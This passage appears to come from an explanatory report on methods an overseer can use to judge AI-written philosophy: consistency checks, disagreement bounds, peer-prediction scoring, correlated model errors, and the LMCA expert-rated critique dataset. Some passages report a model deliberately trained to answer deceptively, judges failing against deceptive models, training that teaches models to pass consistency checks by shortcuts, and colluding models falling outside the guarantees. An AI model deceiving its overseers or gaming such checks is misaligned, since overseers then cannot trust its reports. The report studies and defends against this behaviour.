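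The two most consistent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, had average gaps of only about two percentage points. All seven models almost always passed simple tests, such as whether the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 100%. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini failed more than half of the negation checks that Paleka and colleagues gave it. Negation checks may no longer reveal much about the best models, so the overseer should use checks that require several steps of inference.

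Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to separate contradictions that depend on the wording from those that persist. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large gaps on average, but much of GLM's gap depended on the wording, while more of Gemini's persisted. After allowing for chance, the persistent part was about three percentage points for GLM and seven for Gemini at probabilities near 50%. Averaging over several wordings would therefore reduce GLM's contradictions more than Gemini's.

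Longer reasoning does not reliably make a model's answers more consistent. Potash found that when a model reasoned at greater length about one wording of a question than another, its answers were no more consistent. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports mixed results for logic questions. GPT-5.4-mini got 98.9% of the original questions right but answered consistently across all the reformulations of a question only 60.3% of the time. Turning on its reasoning mode raised its consistency to 85.4%. The larger GPT-5.4 was consistent 86.6% of the time, and reasoning did not improve its overall figure.

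### Evidence from conceptual questions

All of these questions have answers that somebody eventually learned or could calculate. For conceptual questions, the nearest substitute is expert judgement. Oesterheld used the dataset of expert-rated critiques that he had helped build. He had models reword critiques slightly and approved 398 rewrites by hand. Various models then scored the original and reworded versions 20 to 40 times each. A model that gave every critique nearly the same score would look very consistent, so he divided each model's inconsistency by the overall variance of its scores. He then compared this ratio with how badly the model's ranking of critiques matched the experts' ratings.

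Inconsistency and error had a correlation of 0.38 across 32 models after Oesterheld removed one extremely inconsistent model. With that model included, the correlation was 0.19, which could easily be due to chance. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small and fairly weak model, was among the most consistent. A LessWrong commenter who had studied similar questions wrote that consistency rises clearly with general capability, which may explain much of the correlation.

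To hold the model fixed, Oesterheld ran GPT-5 Nano with 116 randomly chosen combinations of prompt and temperature, a setting that controls how much its answers vary. The correlation was 0.24. This is unlikely to be chance, but differences in consistency account for only about 6% of the variation in error (0.24² ≈ 0.06). The same experiment with Claude Haiku 3 gave a correlation of 0.03. Oesterheld couldn't collect more data because Anthropic had retired the model.

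These results are weak, though they may understate the true correlation. The measurements for each prompt were so noisy that nearly all their margins of error overlapped, and such noise pulls a correlation towards zero. The experiment also used only paraphrase checks, which are among the simplest and were much less informative than conditional checks in Paleka's study. It is unclear whether harder checks would predict philosophical skill better.

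ACCoRD covers many more kinds of relation. A score of 100 means perfect consistency and 0 means random guessing. As of August 2026, the highest-scoring model was well below 100, and Cooper and colleagues were very uncertain when models would reach it. They regard inconsistency on a set of questions as a good indication that an overseer can't, by default, trust the model's reasoning about those questions. A model with a good overall score could still contradict itself about the concept of deception, so she should run checks on the paper's own subject.

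### Repairing a contradiction

Once the overseer finds a contradiction, she may want to adjust the probabilities until they are consistent. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that does this automatically. It asks GPT-4o mini a question and related ones, finds the consistent prices that earn the trader her guaranteed profit, and returns the price for the original question.

Four rounds of this with the negation rule cut the average negation score from 0.036 to 0.004, but worsened the Brier score from 0.185 to 0.201. Contradictions under the conditional rule more than doubled, from 0.062 to 0.131. Using paraphrases instead improved the Brier score slightly, to 0.175. Forced consistency did not reliably improve the forecasts or carry over to other rules.

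This is compatible with the proof, which guarantees a smaller total error over the claim and its negation, while Paleka's forecaster returned a probability only for the original question. If a model answers negated questions less accurately, blending in those answers can make a good forecast worse.

Yuan and colleagues obtained better results by using the reasoning behind each answer. They started with forecasts from GPT-5.1 with web search. Moving contradictory forecasts to the nearest consistent ones improved the Brier score by 2.8%. Instead training a small model to read the reasoning for all the related forecasts and revise them together improved the score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the trained model improved it by only 2.7%. A language model without this training removed every contradiction but made the Brier score 4% worse.

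Their small model learned from questions with known outcomes, so nobody could train it the same way on philosophy. But an overseer can compare the reasoning behind a model's answers herself. Suppose the model gives EDT 60% because one-boxers do well, but gives one-boxing 45% because the contents of the closed box are already fixed. The second reason is also an objection to EDT, which the first answer ignored. She should ask about EDT again and include that objection in the question. If the model now gives 40%, the contradiction has led her to an objection that the paper may also have overlooked.

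There is no general rule about which estimate to trust when a model's two estimates disagree. In Potash's test, when the two were far apart, the one calculated from the model's component probabilities was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash but only 28% of the time for Claude Haiku 5.5. An overseer who always chose the calculated estimate would have improved many of Gemini's answers but made many of Haiku's worse.

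### Consistent mistakes

A model can pass every consistency check and still be badly overconfident. Suppose it makes ten claims at 90%, gives each negation 10%, and is wrong about all ten. Across the claims and negations together, its average confidence is 50% and half of them are true, so its overconfidence is zero. On the claims it would put in a paper, it is overconfident by 90 percentage points. Andrews and Sarkar make the same point with a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%, and whose probabilities never contradict each other.

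Greater self-consistency isn't always a good sign in a model, either. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten models produce something with a specified property, such as an example of a concept, and then judge whether it had that property. In a medical test, the more self-consistent models also reproduced more of a set of mistakes that physicians had confirmed. This kind of consistency is different from obeying the rules of probability, and a comparison of ten models can't show that consistency causes mistakes. But an overseer who picked the most self-consistent of these models would have ended up with one more prone to those mistakes.

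Consistent errors are especially likely to go unnoticed in philosophy, because philosophers develop their theories partly by removing contradictions. A model that applies causal reasoning to every decision problem can favour two-boxing in Newcomb's problem without contradicting itself, and another model can do the same for one-boxing. At most one is right, but both could get full marks on ACCoRD.

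### Training on the checks

Oesterheld hopes consistency can eventually serve as a training signal for philosophical skill. Experts who disagree about Newcomb's problem can often agree on how the answers to two questions should relate, and AI systems can generate and grade many such questions. Training a model to answer them consistently might require it to reason through the issues.

Training on these checks might also teach the model to pass them in some easier way. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and total-probability rules. The conditional rule would catch this, since 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5, but training could produce subtler shortcuts that satisfy all the rules in use.

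The evidence so far comes from questions with known answers. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) reports that training a model with a penalty for contradictions removed them and improved its accuracy on factual questions. However, the training also rewarded probabilities that matched known answers, which accounted for a meaningful share of the improvement on negations. Adjusting the answers of a model without this training to fit the rules raised accuracy by 8.5 points on negations but lowered it by 3.3 points on paraphrases. The paper also found that larger models seemed more consistent partly because their answers had become "confidently degenerate", which its measure could not distinguish from real coherence.

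Consistency is better evidence when the model wasn't trained on the checks. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), researchers trained a small model to forecast events and then ran Paleka's checks on it. Its arbitrage score fell by 75% on conjunctions and 67% on consequences, but got worse on negations. Since the model wasn't trained on the checks, the improvement probably reflects better forecasting more than practice at them.

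An overseer should ask the developer whether it trained the model to give consistent probabilities, and if so, on which rules. She can test some kinds of logical relation between questions that she keeps secret from the developer, or, as Paleka and colleagues suggest, have another AI system search for related questions on which the model is likely to contradict itself. If a model trained on negations and paraphrases passes those checks but fails on conditional probabilities, she should give little weight to its good results on the first two.

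## Comparing the answers of independent models and people

When two models are each self-consistent but reach opposite conclusions, an overseer can't use consistency checks to tell which one is wrong. However, their disagreement sets a minimum on how overconfident they are as a group.

Suppose 100 respondents, human or artificial, consider a claim. Sixty accept it, 40 accept its negation, and each is 90% confident in their answer. Either 60 or 40 of them are right, depending on whether the claim is true, so the group is overconfident by 30 or 50 percentage points. The overseer can work this out without knowing whether the claim is true. In general, when respondents choose between incompatible answers, the group's overconfidence is at least c − s, where c is the average confidence and s is the share of respondents who chose the most popular answer.

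This bound doesn't show who is overconfident. If the claim is true, the 60 who accept it are underconfident by 10 points and the other 40 are overconfident by 90, for an average overconfidence of 30 points. If it is false, the two groups' errors are reversed. An overseer with a paper that defends the claim at 90% can't tell whether its author is overconfident or underconfident. The bound is also useless when everyone agrees.

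### How much philosophers disagree

In the 2020 edition of David Bourget and David Chalmers's survey of philosophers, 1,071 respondents answered a question about Newcomb's problem, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. About 31% accepted or leaned towards taking one box and 39% towards taking both, while the rest gave other answers, such as being undecided. Among those who chose exactly one of the two main options, 56% were two-boxers, so at most 56% could be right. The survey didn't ask for probabilities, but if these philosophers were 75% confident on average, they were overconfident by at least 19 points. If the right answer is that it depends on the version of the problem, neither camp is right and they were overconfident by 75 points.

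Specialists agree with each other more. Of the 48 decision theorists who answered, 73% favoured two boxes and 21% one. At most 78% of those who took a side can therefore be right, and an average confidence above that would show that they were overconfident as a group. It is unclear how much extra weight their view deserves. In *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (2014), an analysis of the survey's 2009 edition, Bourget and Chalmers found that specialists' answers differed from other philosophers' by about nine percentage points on average. They concluded that specialists in philosophy have distinctive opinions, whether or not they are more likely to be right. For example, theism correlated with specialising in the philosophy of religion (0.35). Studying the arguments may have persuaded some of these philosophers, but believers may also be more likely to choose the field. Decision theory could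 likewise attract people who already find two-boxing obvious.

### Whether disagreement should lower confidence

Philosophers also disagree about how to respond to disagreement. Suppose two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic split a restaurant bill, and one calculates that each person owes $43 while the other gets $45. Each would have been very confident alone, but neither has any reason, apart from the disputed calculation, to think the other made the mistake. Conciliationists conclude that both should become much less confident, and that philosophers who disagree with equally able and well-informed colleagues should do the same.

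Defenders of the steadfast view reply that the friend who calculated correctly has her correct calculation as evidence, and someone else's mistake doesn't weaken that evidence. They also point out that conciliationism is itself disputed, so by its own standard its supporters shouldn't be confident in it.

Deciding who counts as an equal is also difficult, because philosophers' views come in clusters. In Bourget and Chalmers' data, moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, had a correlation of 0.56 with cognitivism, the view that moral judgements express beliefs. A moral realist will therefore often disagree with an anti-realist about much else in ethics. She may take this as evidence that the anti-realist is unreliable on the subject, but the anti-realist can argue the same about her.

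About 70% of the philosophers who answered the relevant question in the 2020 survey said that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree. This doesn't affect the bound, because the bound concerns how many people are right rather than how many are reasonable.

Much of this dispute matters less to an overseer, because she isn't one of the parties. One of two disagreeing AI systems may have reasoned correctly and be entitled to its 90% confidence, but she can't use that fact until she knows which one. If the systems have equally good records on similar questions and she can't judge the arguments herself, she should assign the claim a probability of about 50%. To favour one side, she needs evidence such as better calibration on proxy tasks or a flaw in one of the arguments.

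### Using other models to find confident mistakes

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, asking it again won't reveal the mistake. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, tested whether other models can. They collected several answers from the model under test and from a few models of similar size, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning on a scale where 1 means identical. They then calculated

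own uncertainty = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers,

total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between its answers and the other models' answers,

cross-model disagreement = total uncertainty − own uncertainty.

Suppose a model's answers have an average similarity of 0.95 to each other but only 0.40 to the answers of other models. Its own uncertainty is 0.05, so it appears very confident. Its total uncertainty is 0.60, almost all of which comes from disagreement with the other models.

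The main experiments used five open-weight models from different companies, each with seven to nine billion parameters, on ten tasks that included trivia, translation, summarisation and mathematics. A larger model judged which answers were correct. The researchers calculated the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, which would be 0.5 for random scores. Averaged over the models, using two answers from each of the five models raised this chance on every task compared with using ten answers from one model. The largest gain was 0.15, on questions that require combining facts from several documents. Even among the 5% of answers with the highest apparent confidence, the wrong ones showed significantly more disagreement between models.

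The gains were uneven for larger models. On short factual questions, the figure rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is not much better than guessing. Both models are now old.

Comparing answers works best when right answers resemble each other and wrong ones differ. Across the datasets, the usefulness of cross-model disagreement correlated at 0.72 with how much the models overlapped in the questions they got right. Disagreement was least useful for summaries, because a text has many good summaries and models can differ without being wrong. Essays on a conceptual question have the same problem. Yes-or-no questions have the opposite problem, because every model that gets one wrong gives the same answer.

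An overseer can partly avoid both problems by comparing verdicts on specific cases instead of comparing whole essays. Suppose five models accept a definition of deception. She can ask each one, in a separate conversation, whether the definition covers each of 20 test cases. If they give different verdicts on eight of the cases, they agree on the wording but not on what it means, and at least one of them is wrong about what it implies.

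### Rewarding honesty without an answer key

Comparing answers is more informative when respondents report what they believe. Economists and computer scientists have designed scoring rules that reward honesty even when nobody can check the answers. The score determines a payment for people and can serve as a training reward for AI systems.

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) asks each respondent for her own answer and for a prediction of how many people will give each answer. Her answer earns

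log(actual share ÷ average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. She therefore gains by giving an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted. A separate score rewards accurate predictions.

Honest answers score higher because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose two-boxers expect 60% of respondents to be two-boxers, while one-boxers expect 40%. A two-boxer then expects 60% of respondents to predict a 60% share for two-boxing and the rest to predict 40%, for a geometric mean of 51%. If her expectations are right, an honest answer scores log(0.60/0.51) ≈ 0.16, while pretending to be a one-boxer scores log(0.40/0.47) ≈ −0.16. By symmetry, a one-boxer also scores best by answering honestly.

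Prelec's proof requires a large group whose members share a common prior, meaning they would have the same expectations given the same information. Frank and colleagues found that the truth serum improved honesty in online surveys, according to *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021).

An honest answer can still be wrong. Prelec and colleagues later proposed treating the answer that is more popular than predicted as the correct one, on the theory that people who know the truth often also know that others have missed it. This rule can be applied to the 2009 PhilPapers project, which surveyed philosophers' views and also asked philosophers to predict the results. Bourget and Chalmers report in *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys* that philosophers predicted that, of those who took a side, 32% would call aesthetic value objective and 68% subjective. The actual figures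 were 54% and 45%. "Objective" would have scored about 0.52 and "subjective" about −0.41, so by this rule aesthetic value is objective. But philosophers may have just misjudged their colleagues, and by 2020 subjectivism had taken the lead in comparable departments. On Newcomb's problem, the predictions were within 1.2 points of the results, so both answers would have scored close to zero and the rule doesn't help choose between them.

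In reciprocal scoring, the method of Karger and colleagues, people predict other people's forecasts. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong track records, divides them into two teams, and pays each forecaster more the closer she comes to the other team's median. If she expects the other team to research the question well, her best guess at its median is her best guess at the truth. In a randomised experiment, forecasters scored this way were about as accurate as those scored against the real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group with neither incentive. The researchers then had highly accurate forecasters estimate how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. Nobody can observe what would have happened without a given policy, but the researchers judged that the recommendations based on these estimates looked sound in hindsight.

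The forecasters could also win by all giving the same lazy answer, such as that pandemics will kill nobody in the next century. Karger and colleagues rule this out by assuming that at least one forecaster always works hard, that the others know this, and that everyone expects careful research to lead to the same answer. The last assumption is hard to defend in philosophy, where careful researchers include both one-boxers and two-boxers. A one-boxer who expects the other team to be mostly two-boxers earns more by predicting their view than by giving her own. An organiser would also struggle to find philosophers with strong track records, since nobody has scored their past answers.

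Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, have participants give probabilities one at a time, with each participant seeing all the earlier ones. After every report the market closes with a fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. The last few participants receive a flat fee. Everyone else earns money by moving the probability towards the final one. If a participant raises the probability from 50% to 70% and the final report is 80%, she earns

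0.8 × log(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.17.

If the final report is 40%, she loses about the same amount. The final report can stand in for the truth because its author has seen everyone else's reports.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if the others are honest. The proof assumes that participants are fully rational, share a common prior, and have information that is independent once the true answer is fixed. Two models that learned from the same articles about Newcomb's problem violate the last assumption. Srinivasan and colleagues report no experiment of their own, and they note that tests of related mechanisms have had mixed results.

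*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is more sceptical of markets that settle by their own prices. It describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which the organisers settled at its final prices because the replications took too long. The market correctly predicted 75% of the outcomes, but this is no evidence that settling by price works, because the traders had expected the replication results to determine their payments.

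*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) reports the most direct test with language models. An "expert" model, which may be very weak, estimates the probability that one model will give a certain answer, before and after seeing another model's answer. That other model's score is the logarithm of the second estimate divided by the first, so an answer that raises the estimate from 20% to 40% scores log 2 ≈ 0.69. The idea is that honest, informative answers are better for predicting what others will answer.

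Qiu and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model to answer deceptively, then trained it again to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This restored most of its lost accuracy, although the expert model had only 135 million parameters. They also compared peer prediction with asking a judge model to rate the answers. Judges did worse than random guessing when rating deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, whereas peer prediction detected deception by models more than 100 times the size of the expert.

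The basic proof again assumes a common prior. A second theorem allows different priors if the pools of models and experts are large and diverse enough, but neither theorem covers models that collude. All of the roughly 37,000 questions in the experiments had known answers, which the researchers used only to measure accuracy. It is therefore unknown how well the method works on questions where the models' honest opinions are often wrong.

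### Judges who make the same mistakes

A model that sincerely repeats a widespread mistake can do very well under such rules. Suppose four models honestly answer a yes-or-no question about whether a definition is correct. Three say yes and one says no. The expert gives each answer a 50% chance beforehand and an 80% chance once it has seen another model give the same answer. Compared with the other three models, each model in the majority earns an average of

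(2 log(0.8/0.5) + log(0.2/0.5))/3 ≈ 0.01,

and the dissenter earns log(0.2/0.5) ≈ −0.92. These scores are the same whether or not the definition is correct.

Qiu and colleagues would expect a better-informed dissenter to do better than this, because someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. If the dissenter explains that most models will overlook a certain counterexample, the expert may predict those models' answers more accurately. But this depends on the dissenter writing out its reasoning and on the expert using it well.

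Language models share many mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set of about 12,000 questions, most with ten options, pairs from a group of 349 models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with about 13% by chance.

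Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Goel and colleagues that also found more capable models make more similar mistakes. Part of this could come from wrong answer keys, since two models that both give the right answer to a question with a wrong key are counted as making the same mistake. The most accurate models make few real mistakes, so wrong keys would account for a larger share of their apparent mistakes. Neither study covers the models of 2026, but the trend gives an overseer little reason to expect newer models to be more independent.

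Shared mistakes also bias models that judge other models' answers. When Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key for other models, this overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, particularly those from the same company, because mistakes they shared with the judge were marked as correct. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because their correct answers were marked as wrong wherever the judge was wrong. An overseer could measure and correct this bias if she had a real answer key, but she has none for conceptual questions.

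Shared causes of error can even make a larger unanimous panel less convincing than a smaller one. Suppose each judge is right about 80% of yes-or-no questions, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct. If three judges agree and their errors are independent, they are right with probability

0.8³/(0.8³ + 0.2³) ≈ 98%.

Now suppose that on 10% of questions, a fallacy common in the training data misleads every judge. On the remaining questions, each judge independently errs 11% of the time, so each is still right 80% of the time overall. Three judges who agree are then right 86% of the time, but ten who agree are right only 73% of the time. Agreement among ten is weaker evidence because ten judges seldom all avoid independent errors, while the fallacy makes them unanimous every time. If ten models all accept an argument on a difficult question, the overseer should therefore check what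 they have in common before relying on their agreement.

### Finding more independent judges

The simplest step is to use models from different companies. Hamidieh told MIT News, in *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, that this worked better than the more complex ways of choosing models that her team had tried. Among the 349 models that Kim and colleagues compared, agreement on errors was about seven percentage points higher for models from the same company and about eight points higher for models with the same architecture. Choosing models that differ in both helps, but two accurate models from different companies may still make many of the same errors. Giving one model ten different personas probably helps less. Kim and colleagues cite research by Wu and colleagues in which changing a model's prompt or sampling settings did not fix the lack of variety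 in its output.

The overseer can use proxy questions to measure how independent her judges are. If two models each get 20% of a set of yes-or-no questions wrong and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 4%. If both are wrong on 12%, they share many of their mistakes, and a slightly less accurate model whose errors overlap less may be a better second judge. She should first check the answer keys for the questions both got wrong, in case the keys are wrong. Models that make different mistakes in physics may still make the same mistakes in ethics, so she should use proxies as close to the paper's subject as she can find.

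People can provide further independent opinions, especially if they write down their verdicts before seeing those of the models or each other, but they share influences too. In Bourget and Chalmers' data, rejecting naturalism correlated at 0.50 with rejecting physicalism, the view that the mind is physical. Asking ten naturalists a question about consciousness may therefore add little to asking one, so the overseer should recruit people from opposing schools. Models also learned philosophy from philosophers' writing, and may have picked up the mistakes of the people she asks to check them.

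Another option is to give the judges different tasks. One can look for counterexamples after seeing only the definition. Another can work out what follows from the premises without seeing the conclusion, and a third can look for earlier objections in the literature. None of them should see the paper's own account of its strengths, which misled many of the AI reviewers in Greenblatt's projects. If these judges reach the same verdict, it is less likely to be because the paper's presentation misled them all. They could still share an assumption that nobody in the field has questioned.

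## Having experts rate the arguments

Experts who disagree about a conclusion may still agree on how good an objection to it is. If so, an overseer can ask them to rate objections to an AI-written paper. Cooper and colleagues built a dataset called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) based on this idea. Each entry contains a text that argues for a view (the "position"), a critique of that text, and at least one expert's ratings of the critique. The topics include decision theory, ethics, the philosophy of mind, AI safety and politics.

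Cooper and colleagues support the idea by noting that philosophers have settled few of their large debates, yet both sides often acknowledge the same arguments as important. This is weak support because philosophers can agree that an argument is important and still disagree about whether it works, so the raters' own agreement is better evidence.

The dataset contained 951 critiques of 442 positions in the 2025 paper. By August 2026, when Cooper and colleagues introduced the Conceptual Reasoning Index, it had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings.

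### The rubric

Raters give each critique seven scores between 0 and 1:

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down its meaning |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing to the criticism |
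| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one point |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

Suppose a paper argues that either of two independent mechanisms would make a model deceive its users, and gives each a 50% chance of existing. The chance that at least one exists is then 75%. Refuting the first mechanism would lower this to 50%, a reduction of one third, so a critique that attacks only that mechanism has a centrality of about 0.33. If the critique makes the mechanism half as likely, the critique's strength is 0.5. The product of the two scores is about 0.17, so a reader who had found the paper convincing should lower her confidence by about a sixth, from 75% to 62.5%.

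Critics seldom say exactly which claims they are attacking, so raters often divide the credit between centrality and strength differently. Cooper and colleagues therefore compare ratings using only the product of the two. The overall score starts from this product, and the rater then adjusts it for insight, clarity and errors. A score of 0.5 means that the critique poses a significant problem and has no extremely obvious answer.

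Raters follow several rules meant to keep them from rewarding critiques for the wrong reasons. They give no credit for confident wording, or for the remark that most philosophers reject the position, since that isn't an argument against it. If the position is ambiguous, they mainly consider the plausible reading on which the critique does worst. They give little credit for a point that anyone who held the position would already have taken into account.

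### An objection that sounds right

One position in the dataset is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of her beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". But the word appears only in a report of what Aunt Dahlia believes, so someone who thinks that nobody has any moral obligations could accept the premise. Three experts gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Another critique is that the second premise involves a moral claim, because if all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do. The same experts gave this critique scores between 0.95 and 1.

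Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9. It noted that the premise describes a belief but still concluded that the premise "smuggles in normative content." Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong verdict after little reasoning. Showing a model examples of rated critiques can make it reason more thoroughly, which prevents some but not all of these mistakes.

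The critique correctly concludes that the argument fails, but gives the wrong reason. A judge who already knew that the argument failed could easily have accepted the critique.

To measure how far a model's ratings are from an expert's, the 2025 paper uses a weighted sum of the differences between them:

loss = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue,

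where each term stands for the absolute difference in that score. Emery Cooper, the main rater, gave the first critique 0 for overall quality, strength and correctness, while Opus 4 gave it 0.9, 0.9 and 1. They agreed on everything else, so the loss is 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.73, about three times Opus 4's average of 0.242. If an expert finds a critique too unclear to follow, the loss uses only the overall and clarity scores.

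A second measure tests only whether a model ranks critiques of the same position in the right order. Reversing two critiques that the expert rated 0 and 1 carries a penalty of 1, while reversing two that she rated 0.43 and 0.45 carries a penalty of only 0.02. GPT-5, the best model in the 2025 paper, had an average ranking error of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings.

### How far the experts agreed

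To test how well raters agreed, four people rated the same 52 critiques of 19 positions. A fifth rated 43 of the critiques and a sixth rated 23. They first worked without seeing each other's ratings, then discussed them for 7 to 8 hours over two meetings and further in writing. They were told to revise a rating only because of a point about the argument, not merely because others disagreed.

The raters' average losses against the group's final average ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. GPT-5's loss was 0.169, so even before the discussion, the experts were closer to the group's final view than the model was.

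This comparison somewhat favours the experts, because the average includes each expert's own rating. If three raters give a critique 0.5 and a fourth gives it 0.7, the fourth differs from the others by 0.2 but from the average by only 0.15. However, Oesterheld also did better than GPT-5 in a comparison without this advantage. On 209 critiques that he and Cooper both rated, his ratings had a loss of 0.139 against her first ratings, while GPT-5's had a loss of 0.208.

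Discussion can also produce agreement through social pressure, but Baig and colleagues' study of research proposals offers some reassurance. They had researchers discuss their preferences in pairs and kept only the confident ones. Agreement between the resulting labels and researchers who had no part in making them rose from 53% to 68%. Conformity within the pairs would not explain that increase, though dropping the less confident preferences may account for some of it.

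An overseer who doesn't have time for long meetings can at least have raters check their own work. Cooper's first ratings of the test critiques differed from the final average by 0.123. After she double-checked most of them before the discussion, the difference fell to 0.077. She could also see the best judge models' ratings, but the team had the impression that these helped little compared with the double-checking.

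The discussion brought all the raters to within 0.3 of each other in most of the large disagreements, but three stayed large. In one of these, the raters interpreted a text differently and still found each other's readings implausible.

Another case concerned the position that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critique uses a thought experiment in which one person is born without legs and the government removes another person's legs at birth. The objection is that it would be odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. The experts' overall ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how compelling they found the example.

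The last critique was of a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The objection was that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 because the experts disagreed about how far anyone making such a proposal would already have considered this objection.

Papers that define a concept like deception rely heavily on intuitions about cases, so an overseer should expect disagreements like the one about freedom. Averaging the ratings would hide these disagreements. If half the panel rates an objection 0.2 and half rates it 0.8, she should report that the experts are divided, not that the objection is middling.

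Experts don't always agree with each other. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates read pairs of AI-written arguments for the same side of a case and chose the one more likely to persuade a judge. They made the same choice for 100 of 180 pairs, or 56%, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Predicting what will persuade someone is different from judging whether an argument is sound, so this doesn't refute the idea behind LMCA. But an overseer shouldn't assume that her own panel will agree as well as Cooper's did, so she should have at least two people rate some of the same objections and measure their agreement.

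### What a high score means

The current LMCA score is simpler than the measures in the 2025 paper. According to Epoch AI, it is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an ideal judge would score only about 85, because the experts' ratings contain some noise.

LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. ACCoRD, which tests consistency, and DTBench, which tests reasoning about decision problems, make up 20% each. If the highest attainable score is 85 on LMCA and 100 on the other two, the ceiling for the index is

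0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest LMCA score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. Scores had been rising roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that scores would start to approach the ceiling about a year later.

The index alone doesn't show how well a model judges arguments. A model could total 73.6 with perfect scores on ACCoRD and DTBench and 56 on LMCA, or with 85 on LMCA and an average of about 57 on the other two. An overseer choosing a judge model should look at the LMCA score itself.

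That score also depends on how varied the critiques are. Experts easily agree on which critiques are worthless, and LMCA contains many of those. If only subtle objections remained, and this halved the spread in true quality without changing the noise in the ratings, the ceiling would fall from 85 to about 63. An overseer with a carefully written paper and serious objections to it should therefore expect less agreement than on LMCA, both among her experts and between the experts and a model.

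A more basic limitation is that correlation doesn't measure calibration. Suppose the experts rate three critiques 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and a model rates them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. The correlation is perfect, though the model overrates every critique by 0.3. In practice, Cooper and colleagues found in 2025 that only a few leading models had a lower squared error on the overall score than a judge that gave every critique the dataset's average, just over 0.3. A high LMCA score is evidence that a model can tell good objections from bad ones, but the model's ratings may still be far too high or too low.

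### Training a judge on expert ratings

Some models are especially prone to overrating bad objections. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to correct this in Qwen 3.6-27B. In one set of test critiques, experts rated 58 model-written critiques and 42 human-written ones as nearly worthless, at 0.1 or less. Before training, Qwen gave the model-written ones 0.72 on average. It gave at least 0.9 to 29% of them and to 10% of the human-written ones. After training, it gave none of the critiques in either group such a high rating.

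The researchers asked Qwen for a single digit from 0 to 9 and calculated its rating by averaging the digits, weighted by the probability it assigned to each. They then trained it to concentrate those probabilities around the expert's rating. If they had rewarded only the right average, the model could have given a rating in the middle of the scale by splitting its probability between 0 and 9.

Training made Qwen better at ranking critiques. Lowering all its ratings would also have stopped it from giving bad critiques 0.9, but wouldn't have improved its ranking. Across five divisions of the data into training and test sets, training closed about half of the gap in ranking error between Qwen and Claude Opus 4.8. In one of these divisions, Qwen's error fell from 0.111 to 0.076 after three passes through the training data, and to 0.053 in a separate run of twelve passes.

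The untrained model may have been responding to a fluent, confident style. The model-written critiques may also have been unusually deceptive, because the researchers had used judge models to select critiques for LMCA and included some that those judges had wrongly rated highly. The trained model kept its advantage when the researchers reworded the critiques, so it hadn't just learned particular phrases. It did worse than the untrained model on Mandarin translations in two of the five divisions, though longer training greatly improved the Mandarin result in the one division where the researchers tried it. Superficial cues that survive rewording could still explain some of the improvement.

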